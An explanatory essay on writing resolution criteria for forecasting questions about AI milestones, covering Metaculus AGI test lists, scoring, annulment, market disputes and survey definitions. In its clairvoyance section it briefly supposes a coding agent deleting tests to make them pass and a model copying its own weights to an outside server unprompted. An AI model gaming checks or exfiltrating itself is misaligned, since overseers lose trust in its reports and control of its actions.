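# Writing resolution criteria and panel instructions for ambiguous AI milestones

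## What resolution criteria do and how they fail

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that settle a forecasting question. If somebody puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 40%, nobody can check the forecast without a text that defines what would count and a person who judges whether those conditions have been met. Forecasting platforms provide both. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and scores them. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough probability. Researchers put similar questions to experts in surveys. People use all of these methods to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and two people who give different answers may have interpreted the question differently.

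### The parts of a question

A Metaculus question opens with a headline, such as "Will an AI system do X before January 1, 2040?" Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators look for a headline that matches the criteria exactly, and for absolute dates, because a phrase like "in the next 100 years" becomes hard to interpret ten years later. The background section follows, giving forecasters a hundred words or more of context. The resolution criteria come next, with fine print for details too tedious for the main text. If the background and the criteria conflict, Metaculus goes by the criteria.

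Most criteria name a resolution source, which is the publication, dataset or body whose report will count. The resolver is whoever applies the criteria and declares the outcome: a person, a panel, a platform or a program. On Metaculus, administrators resolve all questions except a few high-impact ones that name their own council. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, moderators reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. This favours questions that a published number can settle over questions like "Can an AI do a software engineer's job?", which would take longer to resolve.

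An author who names a source also has to decide whether the question is about the source itself or about what it reports, and authors often leave this undecided. A question about when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over is about the organization, while a question about whether a year was the hottest on record "according to NASA" is about temperature, and NASA is only a convenient way to measure it. Metaculus assumes a question is about what the source reports unless the author states otherwise, and by default its administrators will replace a defunct source with an equivalent one. This is a simple fallback rule, an instruction for what to do when something named in the criteria stops existing or working. An AI question that names a leaderboard could be about the leaderboard or about which model is best.

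A question also has three dates. People can forecast from the opening date, and Metaculus strongly discourages edits after it because forecasters have already committed to the old wording. Nobody can update a forecast after the closing date. The resolution date is when the answer should be known, but it is often a guess and is not binding, so the actual deadline has to be written into the criteria.

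Even a deadline with a clear date can be ambiguous, because an event and its official recognition can happen at different times. *From Public Evidence to Contractual Outcome* (2026), a study of Kalshi, distinguishes the event, the source's publication, the evidence that suffices under the contract, and the platform's decision. Suppose a model passes a hard test in March, its developer reports this in May, an independent laboratory supplies the replication that the criteria require in September, and the resolver rules in October. If the deadline was the end of June, the answer depends on which of these steps had to happen by then.

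### Why a question needs an outcome

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a forecast and a realised outcome and returns a number. The best known is the quadratic or Brier rule. In its simplest form for yes-or-no questions, it squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0.36 if it turns out to be no. The rule can't score a forecast on a question that has no outcome.

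A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The outcome in the formula is whatever the resolver declares, so a proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting their beliefs about the declaration, which can differ from their beliefs about AI.

Sometimes the resolver can declare neither yes nor no. Annulment, in the general sense, means closing a question without an answer, so that nobody's forecast earns a score. Metaculus divides this into two outcomes. A question resolves as *ambiguous* when reality is unclear, because reports conflict or nobody published the necessary information. Administrators mark it *annulled* when reality is clear and the question is not: the criteria never covered what happened, or an assumption behind them failed. (Before April 2023 the site used "ambiguous" for both, so the label on an older AI question does not reveal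 which it was.)

Throwing forecasts away when the criteria are ambiguous is meant to be fair to forecasters. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the contract carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will be penalized without good reason whatever the answer.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. For the paper, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions. An expert checked 100 of them and found three that deserved annulment, which gives an estimated rate of about 4% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). In all three cases, the data never appeared in the source the question named. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because their questions ran for three months at most, while Metaculus accepts questions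 that run for decades. None of the twelve topics in the agents' set was AI. The annulment rate for questions about AI milestones ten years out is probably higher than 8%.

Formal disputes are much rarer. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, a study with Roberto Di Pietro, Mahrous (2026) found them in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket contracts, or 0.31%. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so rules five grades harder would have nearly three times the odds if the pattern holds that far. Contracts with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of those that used a mechanical data feed. Contracts with any clause for contingencies, such as a postponement or a missing source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, yet among contracts with such clauses, fuller coverage was associated with fewer disputes.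 Mahrous suggests that contract writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. That seems right, so the raw numbers don't show that contingency clauses cause disputes.

### The clairvoyance test

Before publishing a question, an author can ask whether a clairvoyant who sees the whole future, but cannot ask what the author meant, could give a definite answer. Metaculus credits this thought experiment to the political scientist Philip Tetlock.

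One of the guide's examples of failure is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. That could be a new goal or a bad way of pursuing the old one. If the developers trained the agent with rewards, it is also unclear whether they "supplied" everything the rewards taught it, including what they never wanted. The clairvoyant could see every log file and every weight of the network and still be unable to answer, because the question doesn't define "goal" or "supplied."

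In its guide, Metaculus recommends replacing the big question with several specific, testable ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" it proposes questions about the country's place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP ranking, the dollar's status as a reserve currency, and public debt as a share of GDP. For the AI question, an author might ask whether a developer will report, before a given date, that a model copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions to do so. This operational definition replaces a vague term with something anyone can check, but it is much narrower than the worry that prompted the question.

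A resolver may still be unable to answer a question that passes the clairvoyant test, because the resolver sees only what somebody has published. "Has any company trained a system that scores above 90% on this exam?" has a definite answer, but it may sit on a private server for years. A question can also be completely clear but about the wrong thing.

### Six ways to go wrong

People who write AI questions have found six recurrent faults, several of them in their own work.

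*Ambiguity* is the familiar failure, in which a term has more than one reasonable meaning. One example is a question about when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level with "no hardcoded knowledge". Readers could reasonably disagree about whether hardcoded knowledge includes a physics simulator used in training, or a network structure chosen with the game in mind.

*Underspecification* occurs when criteria don't specify how to resolve a question in some possible state of the world, even if every word is clear. A Kalshi contract on the top AI model of April 2026 had this problem. Gu and colleagues report that its published rule was one sentence, under which the contract would pay out if a particular Claude model was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on April 30. The rule named no leaderboard, and the plausible leaderboards can disagree on any given day. Gu and colleagues, who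 had an AI agent trading on Kalshi, removed the contract from the agent's list. Later versions fixed the problem by naming LM Arena, a public leaderboard.

A *spurious resolution* happens when an event nobody had in mind satisfies the text of a question. For example, if the US government had taken over General Motors to rescue the car industry, the literal answer to "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" might have been yes, because General Motors had a research division for self-driving cars.

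*Trivial pathways* are harder to spot because the right kind of event settles the question, but for an uninteresting reason. Forecasting how efficiently the best AI player of the game Dota 2 would learn in 2020 meant, in practice, forecasting whether OpenAI would choose to build another one, so a forecaster could do well without knowing anything about how hard the problem was.

*Badly chosen parameters* make a question uninformative. A forecast of when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs may depend on a single craft that nobody has any reason to automate, and the date for 99.999% could be very different. Asking whether the world would spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in 2021 was pointless because the answer was obvious.

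The last fault is *bad incentives*, where the best-scoring answer differs from the honest one. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills everybody by 2040 will be scored only if it doesn't happen, so they score best by entering the lowest number the platform accepts. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) describes a similar problem with a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. The reward for a correct yes would arrive when it is worth least, so forecasters again have a reason to lean towards no.

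Ambiguity and underspecification leave the resolver without a definite rule to apply. Spurious resolutions and trivial pathways are a different problem, since the rule may give a definite answer to the wrong question. The usual terms for the two problems are *ambiguous* and *misaligned*. Here "ambiguous" describes the text, whereas on Metaculus it is a verdict on the state of the evidence. A question is misaligned when something other than the intended event can satisfy its literal criteria, or when the event can happen without satisfying them.

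Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* illustrates ambiguity with a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. By then, the two sides needed an arbiter to work out what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant. A question can also be clear but misaligned, meaning that its rules give the wrong answer to the question people think they are betting on. The betting exchange Tradesports once ran a contract on a North Korean missile launch that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment on a matter of intelligence, so the contract resolved as no.

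Reducing one of the two problems can worsen the other. Tighter wording removes ambiguity but can commit the question to a bad proxy. A trusted resolver can follow the question's intent if the wording is looser, but this is also how disputes over the letter and the spirit of a question start.

### How wording gets into the forecast

Forecasters who want a good score have to allow for all this, and the allowance is simple arithmetic. Call the thing the author cares about the event. The question can resolve yes because the event happened and the criteria caught it, or because the event did not happen and the criteria fired anyway:

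P(resolves yes) = P(event) × P(yes given event) + P(no event) × P(yes given no event)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.6 chance that human-level AI arrives by the deadline. The criteria are strict, with an awkward test that developers may never bother to run, so the forecaster gives only a 0.7 chance that the question resolves yes if the event happens. There is also a 0.05 chance of a spurious yes if it does not. Then

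0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44

A person who thinks human-level AI is more likely than not should therefore enter 44%. Entering 60%, which sounds more honest, would worsen their expected Brier score by 0.0256, the square of the 0.16 gap between the two probabilities.

Readers have difficulty working back from a published forecast to the forecaster's belief about the event, because different beliefs can produce the same number. For example, three forecasters might all enter 44%. The first believes the event is 60% likely, but thinks the question has a 0.7 chance of resolving yes if the event happens and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't. The second trusts the criteria completely and believes the event is 44% likely. The third thinks the criteria are looser, with chances of 0.9 and 0.2, and believes the event is only about 34% likely.

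Annulment also affects the best forecast, because forecasters get no score on a question that closes without an answer. The best forecast is therefore the chance of yes given that the resolver declares a yes or a no. With the numbers above, suppose that if the event happens, the question has a 0.7 chance of yes, 0.2 of annulment and 0.1 of no, and that annulment is impossible if the event does not happen. Yes and no then each have a probability of 0.44, and annulment has 0.12. The best forecast rises from 44% to 50%, although the event itself is no more likely.

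These conditional probabilities matter in practice. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a Polymarket contract on US forces entering Iran. Traders knew about a rescue operation for an F-15E fighter, agreed that it did not count, and let the price fall almost to zero. The Optimistic Oracle, the system that settles Polymarket's contracts, then resolved the question yes. The people who lost money had misjudged only the probability of a yes resolution given the military facts, which were public.

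Small differences in the text can do the same without any dispute. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of contracts on the day's highest temperature in New York. Kalshi's contract uses the temperature recorded in Central Park and Polymarket's uses the one recorded at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often differ.

The formula also shows that in a good question, P(yes given event) and P(no given no event) are both close to 1. The forecasts for the question and the event are then nearly the same. In the example, the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.95, and the first causes most of the difference between the forecasts.

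The reverse is true for rare events. If an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance and the conditional probabilities stay the same, the question has a 6.3% chance of resolving yes. False alarms, where the question resolves yes without a catastrophe, account for 4.9 of those percentage points, more than three quarters of the total. People who write questions about unlikely disasters should therefore worry much more about a spurious yes than a missed one, even when the chance of a spurious yes looks tiny.

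### Why AI milestones are hard

Questions about elections and interest rates can have every fault described so far, but questions about AI milestones have them worse, partly because the terms are contested. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five operational definitions of "human-level AGI" in circulation, and Metaculus's AGI questions replace the term with a list of tests. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound nearly the same to a casual reader. Better definitions would not make everyone agree, however. Sarma and colleagues also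 note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Metaculus warns that good questions get harder to write the further ahead they look, because their criteria rest on assumptions that few question writers state: that a source will keep its method, that an organization will go on reporting, and that events will unfold roughly as expected. These assumptions are usually safe over three months but not over twenty years. Few long-range AI forecasts have resolved, so question writers also learn slowly, and a flaw in the wording can go unnoticed for years.

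Resolution criteria can avoid arguments about "intelligence" by naming a benchmark and a score. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, meaning the best systems all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Test items also leak into training data, and a high score then shows less than it did when the question writer picked the threshold.

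Replacing an old test with a new version does not necessarily help. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven AI systems' results on two versions of a test from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The test estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the new version had changed all the scores by the same factor, a doubling on the old version would match a doubling on the new one. Costa estimates that it matches about a 2.3-fold increase, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.0 to 2.6. With only seven systems, the true figure could be close to a doubling. Still, a question that sets a threshold of one working month without a version number leaves the resolver to choose between two tests that may give different answers.

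## Defining AGI by a list of tests

Two Metaculus questions from 2020 are the best-known attempts to define AGI in a way a resolver can check. Each replaces the term with four tests and asks when a single AI system will be able to pass them all. People often quote the resulting dates as forecasts of AGI without mentioning the tests.

### The two lists

A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier question on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording as it stood in 2023. A weakly general system had to do four things, all "easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

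- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In the Loebner contest, judges typed messages to people and programs and tried to tell them apart.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. (In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out which object is too big.) A comparable dataset would also do, if humans score 90% or more on it.
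- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The training data could contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but any amount of other mathematics.
- Learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Rewards in the game are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error can play for a long time without finding out what works.

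The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. Its tests only have to be within the reach of some humans. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copies the question, has this version of the list:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans, and to unmask the machine. One well-designed test is enough.
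- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, by controlling suitable robot hardware and following human-readable instructions.
- Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every task. This is the test now known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt. Generating many programs and keeping the best one does not count.

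A resolver can look up an APPS score in a minute, but the Turing tests and the model car require more judgement because their criteria use words like "reliably", "satisfactorily" and "sufficiently similar". For example, if a robot builds a different kit, somebody has to decide whether it is similar enough to the Ferrari kit.

Both questions can resolve without a public run of all four tests, because they accept a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. Both also name a small committee that can rule. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the verdict comes later. Suppose a developer describes a model in March, and in November somebody shows that it can explore all 24 rooms. The question could then resolve to March, although it is unclear whether the March description would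 have had to mention the game. Forecasters can therefore reasonably assign some probability to dates that have already passed.

### One system for every test

Both questions require a "unified" system, integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. A note in brackets adds that this is not really a test of introspection. The clause is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs behind a common interface. Without it, a developer could meet every criterion by writing a few lines of code to pass each task to a chatbot, an exam solver or an Atari player, even though none of those programs had become more general.

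After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Within days OpenAI also announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of the one under discussion.

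It can also be hard to say where one system ends. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, with the testers' standard software around it, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. If a question set the bar at 90%, the answer would depend on whether the adapter is part of the system. The "unified" clause doesn't settle that, or how to treat a language model that writes a separate program to play Montezuma's Revenge.

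The clause may also exclude fewer systems than its supporters think. In one online exchange, a defender of the weaker question argued that a single system able to do four such different tasks would have to be general enough to do many others. A critic replied that a developer could further train an existing language model, such as GPT-5, on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The system would be unified because the same network would handle everything, but it might be no better at any other kind of task. The defender conceded the point but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this.

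That seems a fair answer for now, but it means passing the list is good evidence of generality only as long as nobody trains a system to pass it. A large prize for resolving the question would encourage developers to do that, making the question a worse test of generality.

### Why the last item sets the date

A list of this kind is a conjunction: one missed item means no. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four items an 80% chance of being within reach of AI by 2030, and treats them as independent. The chance of all four is

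0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

A forecaster can think each item is likely and still have reason to bet against the whole list. If the four items are independent, each needs a probability of about 84% for the list to have even odds. If 2030 is the median date for each item, the chance of having all four by then is only about 6%.

Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since the same progress in AI helps with several tests at once. If the four items always succeeded or failed together, the chance of meeting all of them would be 80%, the same as for each item. If no two ever failed together, it would be 20%. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how the items are correlated as well as how likely each one is.

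The same logic applies to dates. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates when some AI system first passes each test, then the date for the whole list, T, obeys

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The question can stay open after all four tests have been passed, because the "unified" clause requires a single system that can pass all of them. Four different systems may each have passed one test.

When one test on the list is much harder than the rest, nearly all the useful information is about that test. Suppose three tests each have a 95% chance of being passed and a fourth has a 40% chance, again independently. The chance of passing all four is 34%. Making the three easy tests certain would raise that chance only to 40%, while raising the hard test to 95% would bring it to 81%.

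The probability of an AI passing that test may be low for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A company with a strong language model gains little from having it learn a decades-old video game from the screen within 100 hours and publishing the result. The forecast then depends largely on whether anyone will try, a problem the Dota 2 question also had.

Forecasters disagree about which item is keeping the weaker question from resolving. A post on the forum LessWrong, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), names the Turing test, because it is the only one of the four with an opponent. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet 500 units of play money on no, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick pointed out in February 2026 that leading models had already met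 several of the milestones.

The Atari game has defenders, including one commenter who thought the question would be far from AGI without it. This view has some merit, because the game is the only item on the list that directly tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar from limited experience. Exams don't test this as directly, because a system can score well by having read a great deal.

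The model car test is harder to defend, at least for readers who care about the economy or about AI research. If a system could do all the world's office work but couldn't move a robot arm, the "general AI" question would stay open. Critics often call the question too strict for this reason. A defender could answer that "general" ought to include the physical skills of an ordinary person, as some reasonable definitions of AGI do.

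The MMLU item has the same problem on a smaller scale, because requiring 75% in every task makes it a list of 57 tests, one per subject. A system that averages 95% fails if it scores 74% in one subject, and a few badly written questions could cause that.

One remedy is to allow some misses. AGI Society recounts that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and would take success on any eight as strong evidence of generality. If a system has an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten items, its chance of passing all ten is 11%, but its chance of passing at least eight is 68%. With four items, allowing one miss doubles the chance from 41% to 82%. This also prevents a single unpopular test from blocking the result. However, a system might miss the most important item and still qualify, so this works best when the author thinks the items are about equally important.

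### How the forecasts have moved

The table gives the Metaculus community's median forecast at several dates. The first three rows come from The Decoder's article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published around spring 2023, and the rest come from Metaculus.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
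| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

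According to The Decoder, advances in language models probably caused the collapse between 2022 and 2023. The number of forecasters on the weaker question also grew, from about 20 at the start to 747 by the time of the article, so the early figures reflect the opinions of very few people.

In December 2024 the median forecast for weakly general AI was two years away, and it was still roughly two years away in July 2025, October 2025 and June 2026. The forecast date slipped by about 18 months over a period of 18 months in which AI improved a great deal. That is roughly what one would expect if the forecast depended on a test that nobody was in a hurry to run. But the "general AI" median also slipped by about three years between February and October 2025, so a broader loss of confidence in fast progress may explain some of the delay.

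Then, some time between late June and October 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved more than nine months earlier and the median for general AI more than two years earlier. The spread is still wide. Forecasters put half of their probability for weakly general AI between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, and half for general AI between March 2028 and October 2036.

Metaculus lets users list "key factors" behind a forecast, but the five shown for Anthony's question in October 2025 are not very informative. None mentioned the Turing test, Winograd schemas, the SAT or the Atari game. The most popular, with 27 votes, was a Chinese war over Taiwan before weakly general AI. The second, with 22, was a joke about an AI being admitted to an art school in Vienna. The other three were about reliable chains of agent actions, long-term computing contracts, and delays in power and chip supply,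 and each had one vote or none.

Neither question is known to have resolved by early December 2026. Metaculus still had both open in its latest available listing, and AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks public predictions, listed the weaker one as pending on 4 September in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). A question made up of tasks that a typical graduate can easily do remains open even though Astra, according to AGI Society, can score 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

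### A single test in place of a list

Matthew Barnett, another author of Metaculus questions, tried a different approach in 2022. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has only one test, and Barnett spelled out its conditions:

- The test is *long* if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two hours without a break.
- It is *informed* if all the judges, and all the humans whom the judges compare with the AI (the confederates), have an expert understanding of current AI systems and how they fail.
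- It is *adversarial* if the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With ten judges and five confederates, at least five judges must each rate the AI as more human than at least one confederate. If each judge only names one suspect, the AI passes as long as no more than five judges name it.

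This bar is lower than perfect imitation, because an AI that half the experts identify still passes. If an AI were indistinguishable from a person, each judge would be guessing among six participants and would pick it one time in six. If the judges guessed independently, that AI would pass more than 99% of the time. A resolver can apply this threshold, whereas the "general AI" question has no passing score for its Turing test and relies on Metaculus administrators to judge whether the test was well designed. Barnett's version also leaves administrators some discretion, since they have to judge the design and try to exclude cheating and conflicts of interest.

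A single test, such as a Turing test, avoids the arithmetic of combining several tests, but an AI can still fail it for reasons unrelated to its capability. If a judge asks for instructions for making a chemical weapon, an ordinary commercial chatbot will reveal that it is a machine by refusing with a lecture. A developer would have to prepare a model that plays a human convincingly, and someone would have to recruit the experts and hold the event. Experts might also keep finding small signs of a machine long after AI had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass and change very little because it was too expensive to use or the law kept it out of most jobs.

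In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029 for Barnett's test and June 2033 for general AI. The "general AI" list also contains a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which is less demanding than Barnett's, so most of the four-year gap presumably comes from the list's other items, above all the robot. The comparison is rough, because 175 people forecast Barnett's question and about 1,800 forecast the other.

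In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a Turing-AGI Test that replaces imitation with practical work. Ng argues that fooling a judge is the wrong skill to test, because the Loebner contest showed that programs needed to fake human typing errors to do it. In Ng's test, the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-center operator and then taking calls while getting feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

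Ng's main argument for the Turing-AGI Test is that the subject doesn't know in advance what it will be asked to do. Most benchmarks have fixed questions, so developers tune their systems to them, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. Keeping the tasks secret answers the objection that a developer could train a model on the four items of a Metaculus list. Several days of work is also a much better match for what people mean by AGI than an exam.

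The proposal is unfinished as resolution criteria, though. Ng doesn't specify how many judges to use, how many jobs they should try, or how close to the human's performance counts as equal. A judge who chooses an easy job could pass a system that another judge would fail. A forecasting question would need a passing rule as explicit as Barnett's and somebody willing to pay for days of expert time.

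### The headline and the fine print

The case for a list of tests is strongest when the alternative is taking somebody's word that a system is AGI. AGI Society notes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It adds that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also thought Astra might be AGI, named a definition or a threshold. Ng complains that businesses justify announcing AGI by quietly lowering the standard for it. An announcement that "AGI has arrived" resolves neither Metaculus question, because the developers would have to state that their system meets the listed criteria.

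Bettors seem to value an explicit list of tests. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 took its milestone from Metaculus but would resolve yes only if "industry experts" agreed that AI had reached it. One user wanted to bet but declined, objecting that industry experts are biased and that the market didn't define what they would have to agree on. The trader who bet on no because of Montezuma's Revenge relied on the Metaculus list, which the experts could have ignored.

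The first objection to lists is that a forecast can be misunderstood when it is quoted away from the site. In an early version of the weaker question, a system that passed its four tests counted as "an artificial general intelligence". The title now says "weakly general AI", but the qualifier is easily dropped. The Decoder reported the forecast under a headline about human-like AI by 2026. The article described some of the tests, but it also said that the system must be able to explain how it works, which is close to the introspection that the question's note plays down. Manifold's *AGI When?* has a similar gap between its test and how the forecast is presented. It resolves on a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with Barnett's question as one suggested model, and it supplies the date for a large AGI clock on the site's AI page.

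A critic in another online discussion called both Metaculus questions bad. All the tasks are short, so an AI could pass every one and still be unable to replace most office workers, who have to sustain projects for weeks. The questions could also resolve too late if a very powerful system kept failing the Turing test because of its refusals. In the terms used earlier, they are misaligned in both directions. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that its creator will find it absurd to call the system that resolves the harder question AGI, but the market is tiny and depends on one person's feelings.

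The same critic doubted that forecasters follow the detailed criteria at all, and thought they might be forecasting their own idea of AGI. Another participant found that hard to accept of a leading forecasting site, whose users ought to read the criteria, and thought the medians were far too early if they had. Elsewhere, a commenter suspected that most regular users know very well how a question's wording departs from its intent. If forecasters follow the text, the median is a good forecast of an odd event, but if they follow the headline, it combines forecasts based on each person's own definition of AGI, and the resolver will still score it against the written criteria.

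Metaculus' own forecasts allow a partial check. A third question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Its median was 28.1 months when the median date for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for "general AI". In October 2025 the same sum gave a gap of about three years. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people had answered the third question. Still, superintelligence arriving before general AI makes sense only if "general" depends on a test like building a model Ferrari, or if people are answering the three questions with different ideas of AGI.

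## Defining human-level AI by the work it can do

When people say "human-level AI", they often have jobs in mind. A question can leave out the exams and model cars and ask directly whether machines can do the work that people do. A developer would find it hard to meet this criterion without building machines that come close to doing that work. But the question is hard to judge, because somebody has to compare machines with workers across a whole economy.

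### Every task or every occupation

The best-known wordings come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that runs a large survey of AI researchers. Both go back to the first survey in 2016, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the survey of October 2023, in which 2,778 researchers took part. It used these definitions:

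- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- For *full automation of labor*, all occupations have to be "fully automatable". An occupation qualifies when unaided machines "can accomplish it better and more cheaply" than people can. The survey adds that it is enough if such machines "could be built".

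Both definitions include an instruction for respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and another that reads "Think feasibility, not adoption."

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to think of an occupation they couldn't take over, so full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI. But the researchers surveyed expected it later. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, the two dates Sarma and colleagues cite. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the gap between the 50% dates was also more than sixty years.

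The survey assigned people to questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from asking different kinds of researcher. It also appears in the raw answers, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed. The median estimate of the chance that AI could do the work within 20 years was 30% when the question covered every task and 2% when it covered every occupation.

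Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If researchers expected a war or some other disaster to interrupt science, they would give later dates for full automation. A rough calculation suggests this can't be the main reason. By the survey's method, Adamczewski puts the chance of full automation by 2051 at 20%, while the chance of HLMI by then, given undisrupted science, was at least 50%. If HLMI brings full automation with it, then

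0.20 ≥ P(no disruption) × 0.50

and P(no disruption) is at most 0.4. The researchers would need to expect a major disruption of science by mid-century with a probability of at least 60%, which seems too gloomy.

The other difference is the order of the questions. Before the question about full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations.

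An earlier preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggested two misreadings as well. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". That is possible, though the jobs they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Or they may have ignored the instruction and forecast when employers would adopt the machines.

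There is some evidence that careful readers misread the question this way. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents not to assume this. Language models drafted most of that text, but four researchers reviewed it, and the report has a chapter on how definitions differ. If those reviewers could miss the instruction, so could a researcher filling in a survey. Adamczewski also found that answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. Two readings of the question would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary disagreement.

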